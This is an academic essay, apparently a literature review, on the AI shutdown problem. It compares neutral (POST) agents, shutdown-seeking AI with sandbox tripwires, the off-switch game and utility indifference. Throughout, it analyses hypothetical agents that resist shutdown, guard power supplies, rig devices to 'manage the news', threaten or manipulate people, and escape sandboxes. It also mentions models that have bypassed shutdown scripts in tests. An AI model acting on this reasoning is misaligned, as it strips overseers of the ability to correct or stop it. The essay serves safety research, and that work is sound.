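Suppose the novelist, who could want to finish her book in either of two ways, satisfied POST. If she were going to die at fifty, she would want to have written as much as possible by fifty, and if she were going to die at eighty, as much as possible by eighty. She would work hard at the book, but she wouldn't give up a page of it to live from fifty to eighty, even if the extra years would let her finish. She would care how her life went given each length it might have, but would have no reason to make it longer. In Williams's terms, she would come very close to having only conditional desires.

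POST also adds a rule for choosing under risk, which the idea of a cancelled desire lacked. It leaves lives of different lengths unranked, just as McDaniel and Bradley leave a cancelled goal unranked, but Neutrality gives the agent a rule for choosing when it doesn't know which length it will get. A clip that the agent makes before an early shutdown still counts, so the agent has a reason to keep working even when it expects to stop soon.

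The agent resembles Williams's person only in how it chooses, since Thornley defines preference in terms of reliable choice and Williams was writing about a person's reasons. Within those limits, the agent is further from wanting to survive than Williams's person is. Someone with only conditional desires is very close to indifferent between living and dying, so a small improvement in what life offers might be enough to make them prefer living. The agent has a preferential gap between shorter and longer runs, so it won't come to prefer the longer run however good that run becomes.

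A POST agent also lacks the incentive to quit found in the agent whose goal was being off *or* making clips. Someone whose only relevant desire is to be free of pain has a reason to die if the life ahead holds nothing but pain. But a POST agent wouldn't give up a single clip to stop sooner, even if every further step would destroy ten of its paperclips. It therefore won't switch itself off when its work is going badly by its own standards, so somebody else has to notice and press the button.

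A POST agent also lacks preferences between lives of different lengths, whatever those lengths are. People often want to live until a particular time, as when a parent badly wants another ten years but is fairly relaxed about what happens after that. A POST agent has no such time in mind, so if someone stopped it one step before it completed a proof that had taken it a year, it would not have given up anything to get that last step.

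## Wanting to be shut down, or deferring to those who ask

A POST agent has no reason to stop when its work is going badly. Other researchers have tried to give a machine such a reason, either by making shutdown its goal or by having it treat a person's request to stop as a reason to stop. Both approaches leave the machine's goals categorical. It still cares whether it runs, and the designer tries to make it care in a way that suits the people in charge.

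### Shutdown as the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. Such a machine would be useless if it could reach its off switch immediately, so they would put obstacles in the way. The switch might be in a safe that the owners open once the machine has finished its tasks. The machine would work because working helps it achieve its goal, just as the coffee robot stays on because staying on helps it achieve its own.

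*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a second version, in which the machine would be instructed to shut itself down if it can and, failing that, to help people. Useful work is then its next-best aim instead of a condition for being shut down.

In Williams's terms, such a machine has a categorical desire not to go on. The desire isn't conditional on the machine running, and it settles whether the machine will run, just as a categorical desire to live settles whether the person considering suicide in Williams's example will go on living. In the paperclip example, the machine would rank Quit first, then Allow, then Resist. It would ignore the clips unless somebody had made them a means to shutdown or a second-best goal.

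Goldstein and Robinson think the goal of being shut down is easier to define than most. Nobody knows how to specify human flourishing for a machine, but a machine might count as shut down when its use of computing power falls below some threshold. Trainers could put a shutdown button in the training environment and reward the machine for pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson admit that the machine might learn to care about pressing the button and not about shutting down, in which case it would want to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Conitzer notes that a machine that cared only about shutdown might bring it about in some terrible way, such as blowing up the world. He suggests that the goal should be to shut down by pressing the button.

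They also expect a machine with this goal to stop once it succeeds. A machine that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it may keep counting and making spares until it competes with people for resources. A machine that has shut down can't keep checking. A machine that wants to shut down is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has done so, since, as Descartes pointed out, anything that is thinking can be sure that it exists.

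A machine that wants to be shut down might be dangerous beforehand if it feared that it would get only one try and so tried to disable anybody who could interfere. Goldstein and Robinson answer that simply trying to shut itself down would be more reliable than fighting humanity, and that people could always end the fight by letting the machine shut down. They are more worried about a machine that wants only a temporary shutdown, because it might set up defences to protect itself while it was off.

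### Why a dangerous machine would switch itself off

The obstacles can also test a machine's abilities. Suppose the safe has a cryptographic lock, and the machine thinks it has a 0.01 chance of cracking it and a 0.95 chance that its owners will shut it down once it has done its work, so it does the work. If it later becomes a skilled hacker and its estimate for the lock rises to 0.99, it cracks the safe and switches itself off. The owners lose a worker, but they learn that it could hack, and it has done no harm. Goldstein and Robinson compare this to a tripwire. Another tripwire could be a website with instructions for shutting down, which a machine would find only if it had learned to get online.

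Conitzer develops this into a pair of nested sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry them is enough to escape it, and a simple, fast shutdown button lies between the two. If the builders fear that the machine will manipulate people, they could let it open the inner sandbox by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating anyone. This machine would try to set off the tripwire, whereas an ordinary tripwire has to catch a machine that may be trying to avoid it.

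Conitzer thinks this has an advantage over schemes that rely on people to press the button. Those schemes need people who can tell when a machine has become dangerous and who will then give up the benefits of running it.

### Misbehaving to get switched off

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown as a goal because they expected the machine to manipulate people into switching it off. In the example of the safe, honest work gives the machine a 0.95 chance of shutdown. If it threatened somebody instead, its owners would probably shut it down at once, and if it put the chance of that at 0.99, it would do better to make the threat. The machine therefore has more to gain from being dangerous when people switch off dangerous machines more reliably.

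Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem with the obstacles, which designers can correct by trial and error. If a machine meant to draw cute animals draws disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, little harm is done and its makers can adjust the next version. They suggest punishing bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which would reduce the machine's computing power until it was almost off but unable to speed up the process, so that honest work would be a better way to get shut down.

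This should work for disturbing pictures. It is less convincing for serious threats, because the machine has to believe that its owners would stick to the slow method in an emergency. A clever machine would know that its owners would be foolish not to use a quick shutdown if it would prevent a disaster.

Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using such machines only during development. Engineers could check their methods on machines that want to shut down before using them to build machines with ordinary goals. Customers would never encounter a machine that tried to annoy them into switching it off, but the machines they used would lack the safeguard of wanting to shut down. A shutdown-seeking machine may also resist attempts to change its goal, because it is less likely to shut down if it stops wanting to. Goldstein and Robinson accept this and say their approach aims at safety without requiring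 that people be able to correct the machine's goals.

### Conitzer's doubts

Conitzer is cautious about the proposal, and most of his paper is about what could go wrong. His first worry is that if a machine managed to switch itself off, its makers might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Competition between companies might push them to keep doing so until they had a dangerous machine that couldn't get out.

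A second worry is that people might come to depend on a machine that works safely for years and then finds the way out. Going back to an older model might not help if the escape relied on a widely published discovery, since the older model could use it too. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that a machine either solves at once or never solves.

Puzzles of this kind might also stop the machine from wasting effort. If shutdown takes strict priority over the task, the machine will prefer even a tiny extra chance of escape to any amount of useful work, and will turn to the task only when further attempts to escape add nothing to its chances. Conitzer thinks designers could make it give up after a short while, and would have commercial reasons to do so.

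He is less confident that a capable machine would pursue the goal as written. Its training might have taught it always to finish what people give it, so that it put off shutdown until it had done the second-best task as well as possible, perhaps by making large changes to the world. It might come to care about something else entirely. Or it might reason that other machines in its position would probably choose as it does, and so stay on to help them shut down in the hope that they would do the same for it. (He suggests adding that the machine should shut down without outside help.)

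Conitzer also sketches what a proof of safety would have to assume. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a machine between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That machine must escape and press the button at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. The proof takes two lines, and he offers it mainly to show how demanding the assumptions are. Developers would have to foresee every dangerous ability, and progress could have no sudden jumps.

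### Staying on to approach shutdown

A machine trained to want shutdown might learn to want the steps towards it for their own sake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when the reward that trains an agent treats means as ends. People often approve of a step because of where it leads, but a training method may treat their approval as reward for the step itself.

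Their model has three states. The agent waits in the first, where its reward is 0 and it has a small chance on each step of moving to the second. The second gives a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the third, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the first. Suppose the chance is one in a hundred and the large reward is 20. A full circuit then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. If the training reward for the second state is mistakenly 1 instead of −1, a circuit appears to earn 21, or about 0.21 a step, while staying in the second state appears to earn 1 a step. The agent therefore stays there for good, and its true reward is −1 on every step, which is the worst possible result.

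In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level. An agent trained on a reward learned from people's judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because finishing the level would have ended its reward.

Marklund and colleagues apply the idea to shutdown in a short argument, without an experiment. If people want an agent to shut down, its training may reward it for moving towards shutdown. The agent then has a reason to stay on and keep collecting that reward. Shutdown seems especially prone to this mistake, because an agent can shut down only once but may be able to keep moving towards shutdown indefinitely. Rewarding only the completed shutdown would avoid the problem, but agents usually learn more slowly from a reward that comes only at the end.

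### The off-switch game

The other approach gives the machine a goal that people share but makes it unsure what that goal requires. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is trying to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. The robot has a plan whose value to the person is U. It can carry out the plan without asking, which amounts to disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the person about the plan and wait for them to let it go ahead or switch it off.

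Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | Plan is worth +10 (probability 0.6) | Plan is worth −20 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and defer | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the person stops the plan in exactly the cases where it would do harm. In general, if the person knows U and lets the robot act only when U is not negative,

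E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. The two sides are equal if the robot is sure that the plan is good or sure that it is bad. If it thinks both are possible, deferring is strictly better, even if it is 99 per cent confident that the plan is good. Unlike a shutdown-seeking machine, the robot also has no reason to switch itself off.

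The result depends on the person's choice carrying information. If somebody pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring in the example would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot has a reason to accept being switched off by a person but to avoid being switched off by a bolt of lightning.

If the person in the example chose wrongly with probability e, deferring would be worth 6 − 14e, so it would still be the best choice as long as e was below about 43 per cent. For a robot that is nearly certain, deferring is best only at much lower error rates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the person becomes less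 reliable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person whose reasoning is limited and similarly finds that the robot will disable its switch unless it is uncertain about what the person wants.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing plans to propose. In simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and the loss from exaggerating the uncertainty grew with the number of plans it had to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention that their model lets the robot learn about the person's wishes only from the person's decision. A robot that could learn about them in some other way might disable its switch, find out what it needed, and then decide for itself.

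### A robot that thinks the person may be wrong

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that a small amount of error can undo the result. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice always answers correctly, she approves 90 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 40.5, which is only 0.5 more than booking without asking.

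Asking gains only half a point, and a small chance of a misleading answer can cancel that gain. Alice might mumble, lie, or deceive herself about what she likes. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which falls below 40 when e is more than about 1.2 per cent, so Rob books the hotel without asking. If Rob were more confident to begin with, an even smaller chance of error would lead him to do the same.

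This is because deferring involves more than finding out what Alice thinks. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good implies that free information never makes an ideally rational agent worse off in expectation. But an agent that defers also gives up the option of ignoring the answer. With a 2 per cent chance of error, Rob would do best to listen to Alice and then book the hotel whatever she said, which Neth calls cold comfort.

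Even the value of listening depends on assumptions that real machines may not meet. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can rationally avoid evidence because it might mislead them. Good's theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs perfectly, which in general takes more computation than any realistic machine can do.

One could reply that Rob is right not to defer if Alice really is unreliable and the hotel really is a good bet. Neth grants that not deferring is reasonable if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want, and specifying the right starting beliefs about that is presumably just as hard. A robot with strange beliefs might be confident that people would welcome a cure for climate change that permanently turned the sky orange, and go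 ahead without asking.

This is a problem for any guarantee that robots will defer, but Neth doesn't claim that they would usually refuse. In the example with values of +10 and −20, the robot defers to a person who is wrong four times in ten. The danger comes from confident machines, and a machine may well be confident even when it misunderstands what people want.

### Being asked and being alive

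Thorstad treats the dog that drops its food when told to as having a preference that depends on a request. To bring such preferences into the set-up of Thornley's theorem, he adds a step in which a person may request a shutdown before the agent decides whether to interfere with the button. The request can make a difference in two ways.

A request to shut down can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose that carrying on is normally worth 10 to the agent but −1,000 if it leads to disaster, and that being off is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 0.001, carrying on is worth 8.99. If an urgent request raises that chance to 0.05, carrying on is worth −40.5 and the agent wants to stop. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning. This doesn't really avoid the theorem, since the agent may still meet all six assumptions. The request moves the agent from the half of the theorem where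 it prevents a press to the half where it causes one, which is what the person asking wants. But the agent will stop only if it trusts the request, so Neth's objection applies here too.

The request can also matter in itself. An agent that respects people's wishes would see a difference between stopping when asked and blocking the button instead, even if everything afterwards were the same. This does escape the theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care about the tampering.

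*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also makes the instruction part of what the agent is choosing about. In its model, blocking a shutdown should always be a worse choice when the instruction is to shut down, and causing one should always be a worse choice when it isn't. Non-Archimedean utilities can rank one consideration above any amount of another. A request would need that kind of priority to outweigh any number of cups of coffee.

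Being asked to shut down is a different condition from Williams's condition of being alive. An agent that is asked is still running, and it then prefers to be off. On Williams's model, shutdown ends the agent's concern with its goal and leaves it with no preference either way. The obedient agent also has the usual reasons to protect itself until somebody asks it to stop. It would run from lightning, as the robot in the off-switch game would, while a shutdown-seeking machine would run towards it and an agent with only conditional desires would have no reason to do either.

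Like Masetto's intention to beat Don Giovanni, a preference for doing something if asked doesn't settle whether to prevent the condition from being met. A dog that knows what its owner will say may carry its food out of earshot. Thorstad recognises this, and his version of the shutdown problem separately requires agents not to prevent requests. An agent that valued the information in a request would have a reason to listen for it, but one that only disliked disobeying would also need to care what people would have asked.

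### Why Thornley doesn't rely on trained obedience

Thornley doubts that a trained dislike of tampering would be general enough. Developers would put an agent in a situation where it can block a person's access to the shutdown button, and reward it less for doing so until it reliably lets the person through. The agent might then have learned a general aversion to interfering with its own shutdown, or only an aversion to the particular methods its trainers punished.

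The agent could avoid shutdown in many other ways. It could hide behaviour that people wouldn't like, talk them out of pressing the button with misleading arguments, make promises or threats, or get another agent to block the button. Trainers could punish each of these in turn and still not know which lesson the agent had learned, because nobody understands how these systems work inside well enough to check. An agent that is patient enough to be useful may also be willing to put a lot of effort into finding a method that its trainers missed.

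Thorstad replies that developers need to instil this specific aversion only if the agent would otherwise tend to ignore people. An agent that has learned to care about human wishes in general would already have a reason not to build a decoy button.

It is hard to settle by argument whether a general concern for human wishes is easier to instil than a general aversion to tampering. Thornley's doubt about distinguishing a general lesson from a set of specific ones seems to apply to both. Thorstad's case seems stronger for emphatic warnings of catastrophe than for everyday work, where the stakes are low, requests are often ambiguous, and some models have bypassed shutdown scripts in tests.

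### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both companies ask for something close to deference. In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the ability of the people legitimately responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may voice disagreement and decline to take part in things it finds wrong, but it shouldn't lie, commit sabotage or try to escape to get its way.

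The robot in the off-switch game defers because it is unsure that its plan is good, so its deference weakens as it grows more confident. Anthropic, by contrast, wants Claude's commitment to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgement, which would meet Neth's objection if training could achieve it. That commitment is closer to that of Thorstad's agent, which gives weight to the request itself.

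The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid its models to adopt goals of their own as ends in themselves, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. That rule alone wouldn't stop the coffee robot from resisting shutdown, because the robot values survival only as a means of fetching coffee. OpenAI deals with means in a separate rule for models that work with some independence. It requires people to agree on the limits of the work in advance, including a time or event after which the model must stop unless somebody renews its permission.

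Neither company asks its models to want shutdown or to have goals that lapse when they stop running. OpenAI comes closer to the second by trying to limit a model's goals to those that follow from its instructions. But a model with only those goals could still have a reason to keep running until it had carried out the instructions, so the agreed stopping point has to remove that reason.

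## Whether shutdown stays possible under each proposal

The conditional, compensated and neutral agents all allow shutdown in the paperclip example, because none of them gains by making its own survival more likely. But they can still gain by choosing the circumstances in which they survive. An agent that doesn't mind stopping might arrange to stop only when its luck is bad, or resist shutdown only when its luck is good.

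### Surviving only the good cases

Suppose an agent's work produces its result at the second step, when a market has an even chance of turning out good, worth 10 to the agent, or bad, worth 0. Before it finds out which, the agent can build a device that will switch it off if the market is bad. Soares and colleagues describe the same choice with a coin in place of the market and a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

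An ordinary maximiser that values being off at 0 gains nothing from the device, which would only replace a bad market worth 0 with a shutdown worth 0. Its expected utility is 5 either way.

The conditional agent counts only the futures in which it is still on at the second step. If it leaves things alone, the market is good in half of those futures, so it expects 5. If it builds the device, it stays on only when the market is good, so it expects 10. The compensated agent with the 2015 formula makes the same choice because it maximises the same quantity. When the device switches it off, it receives what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. With the device in place, the button stays unpressed only when the market is good, so the compensation is 10, the same as the agent gets from a good market.

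Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase they take from the philosopher David Lewis. An agent could buy a lottery ticket, arrange to be off unless it wins, and value the plan at the full jackpot, however unlikely the win. If people tend to switch the agent off after what it regards as very good news, it also has a reason to change those people. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that somebody presses the button.

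The causal version of utility indifference doesn't reward building the device. Its agent considers what would happen if someone held the button up, and the market then has an even chance of being bad whether or not the device exists. Building and not building are both worth 5, so even the smallest building cost would deter the agent. Holtman's correcting term has the same effect, because it adds nothing after a bad market.

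Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if its probability depends on what the agent does, and unriggable otherwise. Their proof that an agent can safely treat an event as impossible covers only unriggable events, so it does not cover the agent's own shutdown if the agent can make shutdown more or less likely.

They also suggest avoiding this by tying the reward to an unriggable event that tracks the riggable one. In their concert example, a person checks the identification of one customer in a hundred, chosen at random. The robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on those customers, with the robot gaining for each adult it serves and losing for each teenager. The robot can't affect which customers the person checks or how old they are, so it does best by giving wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Armstrong's quantum event works the same way for a detonator,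 because the agent can't change whether the signal gets through.

### What a neutral agent does about the market

Thornley doesn't work through the market case, but his formula is easy to apply to it. Suppose that stopping before the second step is worth 0 whatever the market would have done, and that the agent always has some small chance of stopping early for other reasons, so its run could be short or long whether or not it builds the device. In short runs, the device makes no difference. In long runs, the agent expects 5 without it and 10 with it. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to build the device if doing so is free.

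If the device costs *c* at the first step, the agent does worse with it in short runs and better in long ones. Neutrality no longer determines the agent's choice, but Neutrality+ does, by adding the agent's results for the two lengths.

| Rule | Leave things alone | Build the device | Builds it if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | 5 | 5 − *c* | never builds |
| Conditional expected utility, or the 2015 formula | 5 | 10 − *c* | 5 |
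| Causal version of indifference | 5 | 5 − *c* | never builds |
| Neutrality+ | 0 + 5 | (0 − *c*) + (10 − *c*) | 2.5 |

In the paperclip example, the ordinary maximiser resists shutdown but has no incentive to rig this device. The change that removed the incentive to survive also created the incentive to rig the device.

Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents manage the news, and his example is more worrying because the agent prepares to resist shutdown. An agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps, and at the first step it sees the result of a coin toss. On one result, it will run for a third step but earn nothing more. On the other, it could earn $3 at the third step, but there is a 0.8 probability that people will shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that would cut that probability to 0.2. Runs that stop early are worth $2 with or without the robot. Runs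 that reach the third step are worth an average of $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, so the neutral agent builds the robot.

His main reply is that the agent has to act before the toss. After the toss, resisting takes resources and no longer improves the mix of long runs, so the agent allows shutdown whichever way the coin fell. The danger comes only from agents that can bind themselves, or some other machine, to do later what they won't want to do when the time comes. Building such a machine also takes resources. If the robot costs $1, the agent does worse at both lengths by building it. Under Neutrality+, any price above about 42 cents would deter the agent.

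Thornley adds that an agent that does bind itself will choose the cheapest method, which is likely to be conspicuous. In one version of his example, a hidden robot costs $1 and brings a 1 per cent chance of immediate shutdown, while an undisguised one costs 50 cents and brings a 99 per cent chance. The neutral agent builds the undisguised robot because doing so saves 50 cents in every run long enough for the saving to matter, and the agent ignores the chance of immediate shutdown. This is reassuring for large physical projects, where secrecy takes effort, but less so for software, where adding a line to a file that nobody reads may be both the easiest method and the least visible.

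He also thinks the arrangement an agent would most like to make is harmless, since the agent would shut down at once after all but the very best news. But that assumes the agent can reach an off switch. If it can't, Soares and colleagues expect such an agent to do damage in order to be stopped. So it may be safer to give a neutral agent an easy way to turn itself off, even if the agent uses it too often.

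In an earlier post, Thornley argued that his approach escapes a dilemma facing Armstrong's, where the feature that keeps the agent from resisting also compels it to manage the news. His argument holds for plain Neutrality, which doesn't settle whether the agent rigs once rigging has any downside. But Thornley needs Neutrality+ to make the agent useful, and Neutrality+ again compels the agent to rig when the downside is small enough. The causal version avoids the dilemma but has a different weakness.

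### When survival is evidence of power

A neutral agent may also resist because it would treat its survival as evidence about itself. Thornley credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting this type of case. In his example, the paperclip agent takes having resisted and survived as a sign that it is powerful, and so can make ten clips at the second step instead of two. Allowing shutdown is still better in short runs, by 1 clip to 0, but resisting is better in long runs, by 10 clips to 3. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice. The Neutrality+ totals are 4 for allowing and 10 for resisting, so an agent that follows it resists.

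A less extreme example has the same result. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be strong, and able to make ten clips at the second step, or weak, and able to make two. If it allows shutdown, it makes one clip at the first step and has a 0.1 chance of surviving either way. If it resists, it loses that clip, and its chance of surviving is 0.9 if it is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. An agent that survives after allowing shutdown is still equally likely to be strong or weak, so it expects 1 + 6 = 7 clips in all. An agent that survives after resisting is probably strong and expects 9.2. When short runs are included, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 7 = 8 and resisting scores 0 + 9.2 = 9.2, so the agent resists.

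Resisting makes long runs a better sample, because weak versions of the agent tend to drop out of them, but it doesn't make the agent any stronger. The causal version isn't affected, because stipulating that the button stays up provides no evidence. Its agent expects six clips at the second step whether or not it resists, so it allows shutdown and keeps the extra clip. Giving a neutral agent causal decision theory wouldn't help, because that theory concerns how an agent treats its own choices, while the neutral agent treats the length of its run as evidence.

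One of Thornley's replies is that surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. He expects agents to be less sure of people's tolerance than of their own power, so evidence of tolerance will usually matter more to them. That may be true of an agent that knows its abilities well, but it is less plausible for a new system whose makers are still finding out what it can do.

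A more ingenious reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even better evidence of power than surviving after a serious one, so a neutral agent would put very little into resisting. In the example given, this raises its chance of surviving by only one in ten thousand. The reply works if success depends on effort. But deleting a shutdown script, like blocking a door with a chair, uses hardly any resources, and the deletion may work perfectly.

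He also replies that the evidence matters less as the agent becomes surer of its own power, while the loss from resisting remains, and that people can increase that loss. In the milder example, the evidence is worth 3.2 clips and resisting loses the agent one clip at each of two lengths, so losing more than 1.6 clips at each length would deter it. The loss needed to deter the agent grows with the size of the job, unlike the tiny penalties that deter a neutral agent in simpler cases.

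### Comparing options column by column

Neutral agents allow shutdown because allowing it is better whatever length the run turns out to have. Philosophers call this dominance reasoning, and it is widely distrusted when the choice affects which possibility comes about. Richard Jeffrey, Robert Nozick and James Joyce all described cases in which it leads to bad choices, including Joyce's case of a driver asked to pay for protecting a parked car.

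The paperclip example has the same structure. By resisting, an ordinary maximiser loses one clip but raises its chance of reaching the second step by 0.8. Reaching that step is worth two more clips, so the higher chance is worth 1.6 clips, and resisting gains it 0.6 overall. Thornley answers that a POST agent has no preference between long runs and short ones, so it ignores the 1.6 clips and counts only the lost one.

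This answer works for its intended case, since a POST agent that ignores the odds of a long run isn't neglecting something it cares about. But an act can also change what the columns contain, as in the examples of the market and the evidence of power. The device moves bad markets from the long column to the short one, and resisting does the same to weak versions of the agent. An agent with no preference about how probability is divided between the columns can therefore still gain by changing which good and bad circumstances fall in each.

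This gain may not be real by the agent's own standards. If the market is good, the device changes nothing. If it is bad, the device replaces a long run worth 0 with a short run, and a POST agent has no preference between those. Comparing the two options market by market therefore gives no reason to build the device. But Thornley can't tell the agent to compare its options this way, because that method led to the circular preferences among the six options in his argument about lotteries. So a POST agent still needs some rule for choosing under risk, and Thornley's rule favors sorting.

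### Stopping the agent by other means

The causal version has its own weakness. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a post that formalises an idea of Chris Olah's, gives the general form of the method. Its example is an AI that tries to maximize its reward signal but ignores any effect it has through the program that computes the reward, so it has no incentive to rewrite that program. For shutdown, the AI would ignore any effect it has through the button.

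People have other ways to stop a machine, and the agent takes its effects on those into account. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* describes a case in which people try to press the button, find that it won't go down, and turn to bombs. The button hardly ever fails like this, but the agent plans as though it will stay up even when people want to press it. The agent therefore has a reason to stop them from using the bombs, for example by manipulating them psychologically. The people could promise not to use bombs if the button fails, but the post calls that solution brittle and unrealistic. It attributes the problem to the agent's strange beliefs about how the button is connected to people's intentions.

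Neutral agents have a similar gap. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that a robot with no preference about when it is shut down can still take care not to be run over. All runs in which the signal never arrives then count as having the same length. Suppose people cut the power without sending the signal, and the agent can allow or resist this with the same odds and clip numbers as in the original example. Both outcomes of each option now count as having the same length, so the agent compares 1.2 clips for allowing the cut with 1.8 for resisting it, and guards the power supply.

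The designer could count a power cut as a shutdown too, but the agent would then not try to avoid accidental power cuts. Or the people in charge could always send the signal before cutting the power, which would work as long as the receiver was undamaged.

### Blocking the button by accident

An agent can also make shutdown impossible without trying to, as in Thornley's example of a paperclip factory built on top of the shutdown button. In the earlier post, he defines resisting shutdown as trying to prevent the button from being pressed, so his argument that neutral agents won't resist doesn't cover such accidents.

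His reply is that an agent is unlikely to block several separate shutdown mechanisms by chance. This assumes the accidents are independent, but they may have a common cause. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out that an AI system might find another use for the button's physical or computational resources. A monitoring program takes up memory, and a spare cut-off switch takes up space on a circuit board. If clearing away each of these gains the agent a hundredth of a clip, a neutral agent has a reason to clear away all of them. Adding more mechanisms protects against independent accidents, but it also gives an efficient agent more resources to reuse.

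A small penalty would deal with this, because it would only have to outweigh the value of the scrap, and survival adds nothing to the agent's gain. This assumes that training had taught the agent to recognise the equipment as something to leave alone.

The other indifferent agents are no better at keeping the button clear. The compensated agent loses nothing by covering it. The causal agent does prepare for a press, but it plans by supposing that somebody has already pressed the button. It would therefore keep the machinery behind the button working, but might still build a factory on top of the button. A shutdown-seeking machine would keep the button clear because it wants to press it, and the robot in the off-switch game would keep it clear as long as it still had something to learn from the person's choice.

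### This process, these weights or any copy

All of these proposals refer to the agent's own operation. Williams could take for granted what it means for a person to be alive, but a designer has to decide what it means for a program to be running. A program may be one process among thousands that share the same weights, the numbers learned in training. Somebody can stop one process, delete the weights, or change them slightly by retraining.

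The choice matters most if the agent's goal is that somebody makes clips, so that clips made by other processes count as well.

| "Running" refers to | Shutdown happens when | What the agent may still protect |
|---|---|---|
| This process | somebody stops this process | its helpers and the other copies of itself |
| These exact weights | nobody is running the weights anywhere | each process, except the last |
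| Any copy or descendant | the last of them stops | each member of the family, except the last |

On the narrowest reading, the agent has no stake in whether its own process continues, but it still cares whether other agents keep running when that affects its goals. Suppose people want to stop a helper that would otherwise make two clips at the second step. The agent can give up one clip to raise the helper's chance of surviving from 0.1 to 0.9, for an expected gain of 1.6 clips. The gain is the same however long the agent itself runs, so a neutral agent makes the trade. Two such agents with the same goal would each allow their own shutdown and resist the other's.

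Broader readings remove that incentive but create another. If "running" means that some process somewhere is using the weights, then stopping one process out of a hundred leaves the agent running with less capacity to pursue its goals. Each process therefore has a reason to protect itself, unless it is the last one left. For a model that many customers use, people would have to stop every session at once before the agent's indifference to shutdown had any effect. If anyone could download the weights, that might never happen.

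Under the middle reading, if the condition is that these exact weights are running, then changing a single weight ends the run, and the agent has no reason to resist any retraining, however slight. But a copy with one altered weight does not count as the agent either, so the agent would have the usual reasons to protect that copy, including from being stopped.

A designer might instead define the end of the run as the first stop order that anyone sends to any member of the group. Each member would then be neutral about its own shutdown and the others'. But a stop order to one unimportant helper would end the run for all of them, and somebody would still have to make sure that every member actually stopped.

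### Helpers without the condition

A helper that an agent builds need not share the condition on the agent's goals. Soares and colleagues worried in 2015 that an agent might build new agents without shutdown buttons. In their example, an agent writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button, but a utility-indifferent agent leaves out the halt routine if including it would delay the project by even a minute, just as it neglects its own shutdown routine. Carey and Everitt (2023) report in *Human Control* that an agent with the causal version of utility indifference avoids building such helpers because it prepares for both possible instructions. They add that this agent has no incentive to keep people properly informed.

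POST doesn't guarantee anything about the helpers an agent creates. Thornley concedes that helpers might resist shutdown, and in the earlier post he expects that designers will have to train the agent separately to create only helpers that allow it. He thinks they will also have to train it not to care what happens after its own shutdown. Suppose a helper takes one clip to build and will make five after the agent has stopped. If the agent counts those five, building the helper gains it four clips at every length, and the helper is worth more if nobody can stop it.

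Thornley argues that if clips made after its own shutdown don't count, the agent has little reason to prefer a helper that resists. Whether a helper resists matters only once people want it to stop, and a neutral agent expects to be off itself soon after that. This removes a motive for building dangerous helpers but doesn't give the agent a reason to build safe ones, so if the halt routine takes an extra minute, the neutral agent also leaves it out.

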